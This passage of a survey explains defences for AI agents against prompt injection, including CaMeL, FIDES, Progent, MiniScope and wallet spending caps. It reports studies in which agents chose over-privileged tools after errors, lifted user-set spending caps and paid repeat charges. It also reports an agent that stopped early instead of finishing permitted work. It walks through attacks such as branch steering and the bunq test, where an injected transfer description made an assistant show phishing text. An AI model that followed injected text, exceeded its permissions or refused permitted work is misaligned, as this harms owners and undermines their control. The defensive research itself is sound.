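| Dual LLM: a planner handles outside text only through variables | An assistant finds an e-mail address in a document and writes to it | The address |
| Context minimisation: the system deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | A car dealer's chatbot looks up current offers and quotes a price | Which offers the chatbot looks up, but not the discount it gives |

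A team can use most of these without tagging data or writing a policy for every tool, but they are less flexible. The customer-service chatbot cannot help with a problem that its developer left off the list. Map-reduce works for invoices because each document gets only a yes or no answer, and an attacker who could get a file counted as an invoice could have sent a fake invoice anyway. It would not work if the accounts department wanted a written summary of each file.

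When a planner fixes its tool calls in advance, the danger depends on which arguments the owner supplies. If the owner names the boss as the recipient, a hostile calendar entry can only make the message misleading. But if the recipient's address also comes from the calendar, the same design can leak the owner's schedule, and CaMeL's tags become worth the added effort.

### FIDES

CaMeL's planner has to anticipate everything before it sees any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES two months after CaMeL. FIDES lets the planner work one step at a time. Each piece of data has a label that records whether it is trusted and who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES puts the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

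If the planner can't choose its next step without the variable's contents, it is allowed to read them. From then on, its whole input counts as untrusted, and the policies block it from taking important actions. For example, the planner can read a stranger's message and answer a question about it, but may then be unable to make a payment.

FIDES can also give the planner a small amount of information without this penalty. Suppose an owner asks the agent to check three new e-mails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The planner calls a quarantined model to check for a request and restricts its output to yes or no. The planner uses that answer to decide whether to continue. If it continues, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. A hostile e-mail can cause an unwanted calendar entry, but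 none of its text reaches the planner. The label on the answer also records its type, so a policy can accept one bit of untrusted information where it would reject free text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
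| Ordinary agent without policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks that the policies had prevented. It didn't help with the travel tasks, where the policies prevented very few and GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks.

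Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with policies off. With policies on, no attacks succeeded against either. However, AgentDojo's data came without labels, and the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear in the benchmark. A company that labels its own data has no list of where attacks will appear, and text that it wrongly marks as trusted can steer the planner just as the owner's request does.

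### Asking the owner less often

The FIDES planner has no information about the policies it must satisfy, so it sometimes opens a variable needlessly, and its next action is then blocked. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that gives the planner information about the policies and labels. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why and list the tool calls it plans next.

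Prudentia can also ask the owner to endorse a piece of data, which means vouching for it before the planner reads it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of a harmless e-mail that lists ten things to do. The owner can endorse the e-mail once, instead of having to approve ten separate actions after the planner reads it unendorsed.

On AgentDojo with o4-mini, Prudentia solved 73.2% of the tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total across the tasks it completed. FIDES solved slightly more, 75.7%, but needed about 37 approvals. With o3-mini and no human help, Prudentia solved 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%, while an ordinary agent that must ask before every important action solved 24.3%. By this measure, tracking where data came from gives the agent more freedom, because the system has grounds to allow some actions without asking.

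The security results assume that a person would notice and refuse an action that came from an injection, which Anthropic's experience with approval requests makes doubtful. Endorsement also makes each answer more consequential, because an owner who vouches for a list without spotting a hostile item in it has authorised that item too.

Garby and colleagues let the planner endorse data as an explicit step in its program, which a reviewer can later find. Their agent, Randori, solved roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, Randori had been asked to pay a bill by following a text file that the attacker had replaced. Without the ability to endorse data, Randori blocked that attack but could no longer do tasks that depend on instructions in a file. Even when tags show that a payment order came from an outsider,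 the agent can't tell from them whether the owner really owes the money.

### Branches and side channels

A program can contain branches, and outside data may determine which one runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls the abuse of these branches "branch steering". The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner is not allowed to see the screen, it has to prepare for cookie notices, failed clicks and many other possibilities. Its programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo.

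The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. But an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice could make the agent run the branch for closing such notices, and the click opened an attacker's website. The planner had already written that branch, so the attacker did not need to add anything to the program. Policies help little here because a click at a certain point on the screen may close a notice or delete a file, unlike "send this file to this address", which has a meaning that a policy can check. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but found attacks that could get past each check.

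A program can also leak information through its behavior, even when the values it sends don't contain that information. Garby and colleagues found two such side channels in CaMeL. The interpreter updates a variable's tags only on the branch it runs, so a variable left unchanged by a skipped branch can reveal a secret but still count as public. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about the secret data. Repeated attempts can reveal more. These gaps in CaMeL's guarantee are harder to exploit than asking for the data in an email, because the planner writes the program without seeing outside text. An attacker would need a request for which the planner happens to write suitable code.

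FIDES leaves similar channels open on purpose. Costa and colleagues explain that an observer may infer something about the underlying data from the order of the agent's tool calls, and that their model does not cover timing or the size of network messages. To close the channel through tool calls, FIDES would have to forbid nearly all public actions after the agent had read anything secret. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof of a stronger guarantee for the language in which Randori runs. The guarantee rules out the leak through skipped branches, but still lets secret data affect whether a program finishes.

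### Chains of agents and longer conversations

CaMeL's separation can break down when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. Someone had put an instruction in the database. The coordinator's and database agent's planners didn't see it, but the coordinator copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner trusted the whole request as if an owner had written it. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also e-mailed it to an outsider.

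The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool, and the tags stay with the data when it moves to another agent. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with Multi-CaMeL.

The same study gives some evidence that planning in advance lowers performance less for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of tasks solved by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share for those two by less than one further point. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the need for an extra step became clear only after the agent had seen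 some data. These tests also ran without policies, so a fully protected system would probably solve fewer tasks.

Agents that remember earlier requests raise a similar problem, because a stranger's text may cause damage several requests later. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels on stored data from one request to the next. In a version of AgentDojo with linked requests, it held the attack success rate to 0.2%, but turning on the tracking cut the share of tasks solved from 62.5% to 35.3%.

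### The work of writing policies

Somebody has to decide who may read each kind of data and which sources each tool should accept. According to Willison, the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation that users must write and maintain these policies. After two decades of working on application security, he still finds such rules hard to think through, and he hopes well-chosen defaults will spare most people the task. An overly strict policy produces frequent requests for approval, while an overly loose one permits the wrong call without warning.

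CaMeL also checks each call against its policies only as the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might let a long investigation nearly finish before blocking the disconnection for lack of approval. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of every order in which the steps could occur and searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can add the missing approval step and resubmit the program. Because the map includes some paths that the program could never take, CaMeLoT may reject a safe program.

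CaMeLoT can also use a language model to translate a rule from ordinary English into formal logic. This saves the owner some work, but the software enforces the translation, so someone still has to check that it matches what the owner meant.

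## Progent and MiniScope: permissions written for each task

CaMeL limits what an agent may do with data from outsiders. Progent and MiniScope limit the agent's permissions to what the current request needs, regardless of where its data came from. For example, such an agent cannot send mail while it summarises a report, even if its owner often has it send mail for other tasks.

Many agents have no such limit. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the agent is authorized to make a particular call, given its recipient, amount or other details.

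### One payment under Progent

Progent is a check that runs between an agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules, each with four parts:

- an effect, which is either to allow or to forbid
- the tool that the rule covers
- conditions on the call's arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients
- a fallback for blocked calls, which can stop the agent, ask the owner or send the agent an error message

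The software checks each call against the rules that forbid uses of that tool, then against the rules that allow them. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. The check doesn't use a language model, so a persuasive e-mail has no effect on it.

Suppose the owner of a small business asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from Harlow Paper, an invented supplier whose account number is already in her records. A policy for the task, in simplified notation, might be:

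```
allow   read_invoice  when supplier == "Harlow Paper"
forbid  send_payment  when amount > 500      fallback: ask the owner
allow   send_payment  when account == "HARLOW-01"
```

The invoice is for £420, and the agent requests a payment of £420 to HARLOW-01. The forbidding rule does not apply because the amount is below £500. The last rule matches, so the payment goes through.

Now suppose someone has altered the invoice to say that Harlow Paper has changed banks, and the agent requests a payment of £420 to OTHER-99. The forbidding rule again does not apply, but no allowing rule matches either, so Progent blocks the payment. By default, it returns a message with the reason and an instruction to continue with the owner's task. The agent can still pay the right account.

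This works because the account number in the policy came from the owner's records. If the policy's author had copied it from the altered invoice, Progent would have blocked the legitimate payment and allowed the hostile one. The rules apply to each call separately, so an agent could pay £420 to HARLOW-01 twice without breaking any of them, unless the policy changed after the first payment.

### Permission groups under MiniScope

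MiniScope spares people from writing rules by using groups of permissions that online services already define. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to their account without giving it their password. Each service sorts its functions into scopes, such as one for reading calendar events, and the account's owner grants the app some of those scopes. A request then goes through four steps:

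1. The agent's model writes a plan that lists the functions it expects to call.
2. MiniScope works out the smallest set of scopes that permits all of them.
3. If the owner has not already granted those scopes, MiniScope asks for them. The owner can allow them once, for the current session or always, or can refuse.
4. MiniScope checks each call against the granted scopes. If they permit the call, it adds the owner's real credentials, which the agent never sees, and forwards the call to the service.

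Step 2 is an optimisation problem. Let cost(s) be the number of functions that scope s permits, and let x(s) be 1 if MiniScope selects s and 0 if it does not. MiniScope then has to:

minimise the sum of cost(s) × x(s) over all scopes, so that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more functions than necessary. Suppose a plan has to read one event and one setting. An "events" scope permits four functions, a "settings" scope permits four others, and an "overview" scope permits five, including both that the plan needs. Choosing separately would select "events" and "settings", which together permit eight functions, three more than "overview". Such choices are common in practice because 24 of Google Calendar's 37 functions are available through more than one branch of its scopes.

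Counting functions treats them all as equally dangerous. Suppose the agent could get a function from either of two scopes, one that also permits two kinds of deletion and one that also permits nine kinds of reading. MiniScope would select the scope with deletion. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute other weights, but then somebody has to decide how much worse deleting is than reading. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether only one set of scopes has the lowest total weight. If two sets tie, the weights give no reason to prefer either.

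### Drafts by a model that has read hostile text

Progent lets people write general rules that apply to every task, such as a ban on deleting databases. No other rule can override a general prohibition. Each request also gets its own policy, which a model drafts because people would take too long to write one every time. The model writes the first draft before the agent has read anything from outside, using only the owner's request and the tool descriptions.

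Some policies have to change as the agent learns more. After a tool call, a model judges, without seeing the result, whether that kind of call might require a new policy. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a change. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that a hostile result might lead the model to loosen the policy at this point.

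The May 2026 version of Progent guards against this with a solver, a program that can prove whether a logical statement holds in every case. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect without approval only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, so the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues found that 6% of the changes in their tests were expansions.

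Hostile text therefore cannot add a permission unnoticed, but it can influence how the model narrows a loose policy. Suppose the owner's request had not included Harlow Paper's account number and the first draft allowed payments to any account. If the agent then read the altered invoice, the model might restrict payments to the attacker's account. Because this change narrows the policy, it would take effect without approval, and Progent would then block a payment to the real supplier. The attacker would gain no new permission, but the owner might wrongly assume that the narrower policy was safer. Shi and colleagues avoid this in a similar banking example by having the agent look up the account number in a trusted source.

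MiniScope depends on the model in a different way, because its solver finds the smallest set of permissions for the agent's plan, which may no longer match what the owner asked for. If a stranger's text has changed the plan, the solver includes the permissions the stranger's steps need, and the owner has to notice them.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an owner who asks the agent to reply to an e-mail about an event. The e-mail contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope first asks for permission to read mail, then for full access to send and delete it. The owner refuses full access, which prevents the deletion but also the reply. An owner who expected a request for permission to send mail might well have agreed.

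### Attacks, tasks and delay

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o both as the agent and to write the policies. To test MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. Instead of measuring how many attacks it stops, they argued that no call can exceed the scopes the owner has granted.

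| | Progent | MiniScope |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, without and with the system | AgentDojo: 39.9% and 1.0%; ASB: 70.3% and 3.9% | Not measured |
| Ordinary tasks completed | About as many as without it | Unaffected by design if the owner grants what the plan needs |
| Added delay | No figure, but drafting and changing policies takes extra calls to a model | 1–6%, not counting the wait for the owner |
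| How often the owner has to decide | 6% of policy changes | 18–60% of requests in a simulation of three months' Gmail use |

In Progent's AgentDojo test, the software approved every expansion of the policy automatically, as a careless owner might. When the first draft of the policy stayed unchanged throughout the task, attacks succeeded only 2.5% of the time, so most of the protection came from a policy written before the agent had read any outside text. A careful person who reviewed the first draft and every expansion brought the rate down to zero. Attacks aimed at the model that changes the policy raised the success rate only slightly; in an earlier version of the tests, it rose from 2.2% to 4.0%.

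Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel. Progent cannot stop such attacks, because booking the attacker's hotel takes the same permissions as booking any other. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped them all, but the people who wrote those rules knew which tools to trust.

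A low attack success rate also does not prove that a policy is tight, because the benchmark may not include an attack that uses the excess permissions. *Ajar* (2026) measures those permissions by checking which unnecessary calls a defence would allow. In its tests of five defences on AgentDojo, results varied with the model making the decisions and between runs on identical input. One of the tightest defences also blocked the largest share of calls that its tasks needed.

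MiniScope's solver gives the same answer to the same problem every time, which models do not do reliably. When Zhu and colleagues had models pick the scopes instead of the solver, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set for 70–83% of requests, and two open models for 20–34%. For requests that involved several services, replacing the solver with GPT-5 raised the average time from 5.2 seconds to 20.5. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted ones it did not use. A model that drafts policies can therefore be too strict and too permissive at once, and telling it to be more cautious would correct only the second error.

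### Agents choosing among their own tools

Instead of writing permissions for each task, an owner might give the agent many tools and tell it to use the least powerful one that works. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (June 2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues tested whether agents do so when no one is attacking them. Each of their 544 scenarios had one task and six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three tools had narrow permissions and three had broad ones, such as writing directly to a company's database. The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

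Six of the eleven models used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% and Llama 3.1 8B in 55.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The other models were Qwen3.5-397B, MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2. Newer models may behave differently.

Errors caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that runs into an ordinary error may therefore use far more authority than its task needs, even when nobody is steering it.

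Yang and colleagues found that an instruction to prefer narrow permissions helped, but less so once errors had accumulated, and that training helped more. They showed Qwen3-8B examples of good choices, then rewarded it for finishing tasks with narrow tools. This cut its rate of choosing unnecessarily broad tools from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability. Training models to refuse harmful requests lowered the rate slightly for one model but raised it from 50.4% to 60.7% for another, probably because using a broad tool for a legitimate task does not look like harm.

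Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios with eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026). They added a label to each tool's description rating the tool's power from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, as percentages of scenarios.

| What the model received | Used a broad tool before trying every narrow one | Used a broad tool at any point | Finished with narrow tools only |
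|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

With both labels and an instruction, the model still used a broad tool in 39.3% of scenarios (second column), although the first column alone makes the problem look nearly solved. It usually did so after each narrow tool had failed once. It never needed to, because every narrow tool worked on the second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used broad tools, but with the ordinary prompt it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It often tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many owners would prefer an unfinished task to unnecessary use of administrator access. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are an easy addition to enforced limits but cannot replace them.

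Agents restrain themselves even less when someone attacks them. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (March 2026), Zhang, Fu and colleagues connected agents to 122 real tools for managing cloud servers, databases, e-mail and files. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-v3 in two agent designs, with 500 attacks on each model in each design. Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time on average when the agent chose each step after seeing the last result, and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. Planning lowered the attack success rate by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash but did not help DeepSeek-v3.

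These agents had no defences beyond the models' own training, and the attacks were disguised as plausible parts of the work. Some newer models resist known attacks much better, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found with GPT-5.5, so the 2026 results do not measure how often an attack on a current agent would succeed. But GPT-5 was a leading model when OpenAI released it in 2025, so its results show that an owner cannot infer a model's restraint from its general ability.

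### Unforeseen needs and broad scopes

The less predictable a task is, the harder it is to write a narrow policy for it. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects colleagues' hobbies from Slack for a company website. One colleague has posted a link to a blog, which the agent needs to open to do the job well. The initial policy did not allow web browsing, so either someone approves an expansion or the website omits that colleague's hobby. The link could just as easily have come from an attacker, and the person approving the expansion has little information for judging whether it did.

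The central dilemma in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) is that useful agents need authority that can change as they work. The paper adds that organisations rarely achieve least privilege even for ordinary software, citing research that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A fixed workflow does the same job every time, so the permissions it needs are much easier to establish than an agent's.

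*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such systems by the calls they wrongly block, the delay they add and the burden they place on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. MiniScope's simulation gives some idea of that burden. A simulated cautious user made about a quarter as many decisions when approving scopes as when approving each function separately, but each approval covered more functions.

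Outside services determine how narrow a scope can be. Zhu and colleagues counted 84 scopes for Slack's 247 functions but only 5 for the 81 functions of Google's storage service. Even a scope for one function can be too broad, since permission to send a Slack message usually covers everyone in the workspace. Companies also request more than they need. In 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only read features but requested scopes that permitted 50 functions, including changing and deleting mail. Scopes that permitted 32 functions would have been enough.

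Progent's rules can narrow such a grant by limiting messages to one channel or payments to one account. Zhu and colleagues suggest adding similar checks to MiniScope, but they worry that owners who had to approve every recipient would stop reading the requests. The service would still accept anything the broad scope permits, so the narrower limit holds only for calls that pass through the check. Users can add one version of Progent to a finished product without changing its code, but that version cannot check the agent's built-in tools. If one of those tools is a shell that can read the service's access key, a hijacked agent can contact the service directly and use the whole scope.

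## Agents that handle money: when the worst case has a price

Progent can check the size and destination of each payment, but a hijacked agent can still make many payments that each pass the check. A spending cap limits the total, so the owner can work out the most an attacker could take, which is rarely possible when an agent handles e-mail or source code.

### A wallet with a daily cap

In an invented example, an owner gives a shopping agent a wallet that holds $500. Software outside the model rejects any payment that would take the day's total above $20. The owner would need three days to notice a theft and stop the agent. The most an attacker could take is:

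worst-case loss = the smaller of (money in the wallet) and (daily cap × days until someone stops the agent)

= the smaller of $500 and $20 × 3 = $60

The owner can calculate this figure without estimating how likely an attack is or how well the model resists one. But if the agent also has access to anything that can change the cap, the attacker can have it raise the cap first, and the worst case becomes the loss of the whole $500.

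| Days until someone stops the agent | Worst case if the agent cannot change the cap | Worst case if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | $500 |
| 3 | $60 | $500 |
| 10 | $200 | $500 |
| 25 or more | $500 | $500 |

An agent may be able to change its spending cap even if that permission isn't on its list of tools. As with Cline's publishing token, it may reach the permission through several steps that nobody has connected. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine of them lifted spending caps that users had set.

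Smaller details also change the $60. If the cap resets at midnight, an attacker with access from late Monday to late Thursday can spend on four calendar days and take $80. If the wallet refills automatically from a bank account, an agent that can change the cap can also spend the money in that account. The cap also limits the owner, who must raise it before the agent can buy a $45 pair of shoes.

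The US brokerage Robinhood offers something close to this. A XOOMAR post citing American Banker describes agent accounts that keep money separate from the customer's other funds and have hard spending limits and a one-tap shutoff. The separate account reduces the amount in the agent's wallet, the spending limits slow any loss, and the shutoff helps only after the customer notices something wrong.

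### A two-cent transfer at bunq

An attacker may not need an agent that can make payments. In the case study *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, April 2026), the security company Blue41 describes a test it ran on the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

The assistant could look up a customer's transactions and answer questions about them. The sender of a bank transfer writes its description, so anyone who could send a customer money could also put text where the assistant would read it. Blue41 sent €0.02 with an injection in the description. When the customer asked a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the transfer, followed the injected text, and showed the customer a phishing message asking them to confirm their identity to the bank.

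No money left the account in this demonstration. The danger was that the customer would believe the message, because it came from the bank's assistant inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme note that such a message can also mention real transactions. A customer who complied might hand over their login details, giving the attacker the customer's permissions as well as the assistant's. Only the bank's limits on the customer would then limit the loss, even if the assistant had a spending cap.

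People commonly lose money this way even without an AI assistant. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported more than $16.6 billion in total losses in 2024, much of it from impersonation and from scams in which customers approved the payments themselves, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

The attack is also cheap. In a hypothetical case, sending €0.02 to each of 10,000 customers would cost €200. If one customer in a thousand complied and lost €500, the attacker would take €5,000. Each transfer leaves a record of the sending account, which might deter some attackers. Blue41's test was a controlled demonstration and did not measure how many customers would ask the right question or believe the answer.

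Bunq already had safeguards that looked for injections. They missed this one because the text looked like ordinary transaction data when read on its own. Blue41 and bunq discussed four kinds of change:

- giving the assistant fewer transaction fields that outsiders can write
- separating data clearly from instructions
- restricting links in the assistant's answers
- monitoring for unusual answers

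The two companies then confirmed together that bunq's changes had fixed the flaw. Ordinary code can enforce the first and third changes whatever the model produces. The first has a drawback, because the assistant must read a payment's description to tell a customer what the payment was for. In that case the input has to include a stranger's text, and the bank can limit only what the answer may contain.

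### Spending authority by test score

If an agent must be able to pay, its owner can still choose which model makes the decisions. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested how much that choice matters. The researchers gave 12 models 80 payment tasks, in which an agent had to buy data from simulated sellers, stay within a budget and submit an expense report. The agents made real but tiny payments in USDC, a digital token that the researchers valued at one dollar, through x402, a protocol for paying for one web request at a time. Fixed code compared the payments with the sellers' quotes, the deliveries and the agent's report.

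Of the 80 tasks, 27 mainly tested calculation, 27 tested buying within a budget, and 26 were adversarial, with dishonest sellers. Three models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon) each passed 79 tasks, and none of them made a payment or budget error. The table shows those three and three others.

| Model | Calculation and budget tasks passed, of 54 | Adversarial tasks passed, of 26 |
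|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 26 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54 | 25 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34 | 2 |

Sonnet 5.5 did nearly as well as the leaders until the sellers cheated. Its most consistent mistake was paying again for data it had already bought, which it did all nine times a seller asked. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests. Across the 12 models, agents paid these repeat charges 52 times out of 108 and paid more than the listed price 60 times out of 343.

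An agent can pass the benchmark and still spend more of the client's money than one that fails. In one published example, a seller asked both Claude models to pay another $0.001 for a document they had already bought. Sonnet paid and failed the task. Opus refused, bought the document elsewhere for $0.010 and passed. Opus spent $0.022 in total, and Sonnet spent $0.013. The benchmark measures whether an agent resists being cheated, which matters more as the sums grow, but not how much a dishonest seller could take from a larger wallet.

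Chen and colleagues recommend granting each model spending authority according to its measured performance, and checking receipts and prices before payment. Someone who follows the worst-case assumption would reject basing authority on performance, because under that assumption GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna have the same worst case if they hold the same wallet under the same cap.

The recommendation is sound for choosing between models. An owner who gives Luna a wallet should expect to lose money to ordinary dishonest sellers, even without a skilled attacker. Two agents with the same $60 worst case can have very different expected losses, and ignoring that difference would waste money.

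A good score is a much weaker reason to raise a cap. By the statistical method the paper uses for its pass rates, a model that passes all 26 adversarial tasks could still fail about 13% of similar ones. GPT-6 Astra fell for none of the 127 traps it met, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% per trap. At 3%, a seller who tried a hundred times would very probably succeed at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size cannot establish that.

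The traps were also fixed before the test, whereas a real seller can change an offer until it works. Attackers who could adapt did much better against Claude Opus 4.7 on the Gray Swan benchmark. The traps that Chen and colleagues describe are dishonest offers, such as inflated quotes and payees with misleading names, not text meant to take control of the agent, so a model that avoids them could still follow an injection. Scores also don't carry over from one version to the next, as the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 shows.

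A low score is therefore a good reason not to give an agent a wallet. Even when the score is high, the owner still has to cap the wallet at an amount they can afford to lose, because the score is no guide to how much to put in it.

The second part of the recommendation depends less on the model. Repeat charges and inflated prices accounted for 112 of the 141 times an agent fell for a trap. Software outside the model could reject both by comparing each payment with past receipts and listed prices. This would work even if the agent were hijacked, as long as the attacker could not alter the receipts or the price list. The checks would miss most of the other 29 cases, which included deliveries of the wrong data.

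The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. Each model attempted each task once, the budgets were small, and the simulated sellers shared one wallet. The researchers' company, BlockRun, also runs the gateway the models worked through.

Its cost figures also point to a gap in the $60 calculation. On a second set of 76 research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 on data, while running the model cost $2.20 per question, more than 300 times as much. The budget covered only the data. A cap on payments therefore does not limit the bill an attacker could run up by keeping an agent busy without making it buy anything, so the owner needs a separate cap on the cost of running the model.

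### Who pays when a customer's agent is hijacked

In autumn 2026, several large US banks set rules for agents that customers bring from other companies. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that four of the biggest US banks blocked agents that used a customer's login. Outside agents could see accounts but could not move money on their own. According to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Citi allows read-only access through certain data-sharing providers, and Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

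These rules apply least privilege, and the bank enforces them. Banks have concerns beyond security, since Albu also reports that lenders had told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. The rules don't keep every agent out. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks have found personal agents working inside customers' accounts, so it matters who pays for what those agents do.

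From 24 November, Wells Fargo may treat a request that arrives through a third-party AI tool as if the customer had made it directly (Wells Fargo, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). Under the full terms, quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", even when the agent acted on manipulated inputs, such as a prompt injection. The same month, Citi (2026) added a section to its own agreement on customers' responsibility for what third-party agents do on their behalf. XOOMAR reports that Robinhood's customers accept "all risk" for orders their agents place.

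Who bears the loss depends largely on whether the customer authorised the transfer. A US rule called Regulation E caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer at $50 if the consumer reports it promptly, but the cap does not apply to transfers the consumer authorised. If a thief steals a customer's card details and takes $500, the customer loses at most $50 and the bank bears the rest. If the thief instead takes the $500 by steering the customer's agent, the transfer counts as the customer's own act under Wells Fargo's terms. The customer could then lose all of it, even though neither they nor the bank could tell the confused deputy from an obedient one.

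Banks have a practical reason for this approach. A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer told it to buy, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Some banks also check identity only at login, and an agent with the customer's password passes that check. The principle predates the November terms, since the version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* that they replaced already let the bank act on transfer instructions that reasonably appeared to come from the customer or an authorised representative.

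Better records could make it easier to tell authorised payments from unauthorised ones. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, treats the person or institution behind an agent as the legal principal, and argues that market participants need to know who authorised each action and what limits applied. With such records, a bank could recognise a $500 payment as unauthorised if the agent's owner had allowed $20 a day, but it could not detect that a hijacked agent had bought the wrong thing for $19.

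The terms also affect the number of days in the worst-case calculation. Faisal reports that Wells Fargo does not monitor what customers' agents do, and that customers remain responsible until they notify the bank, even if they believe they have already withdrawn the agent's access. The three days in the example would therefore run until the notice reached the bank. Some payments cannot be cancelled, however quickly the customer notices them. Under the earlier agreement, these included instant payments of up to $50,000 each to participating companies that had requested them. A customer who gives an agent their login instead of a small wallet may have no limit lower than the bank's own.

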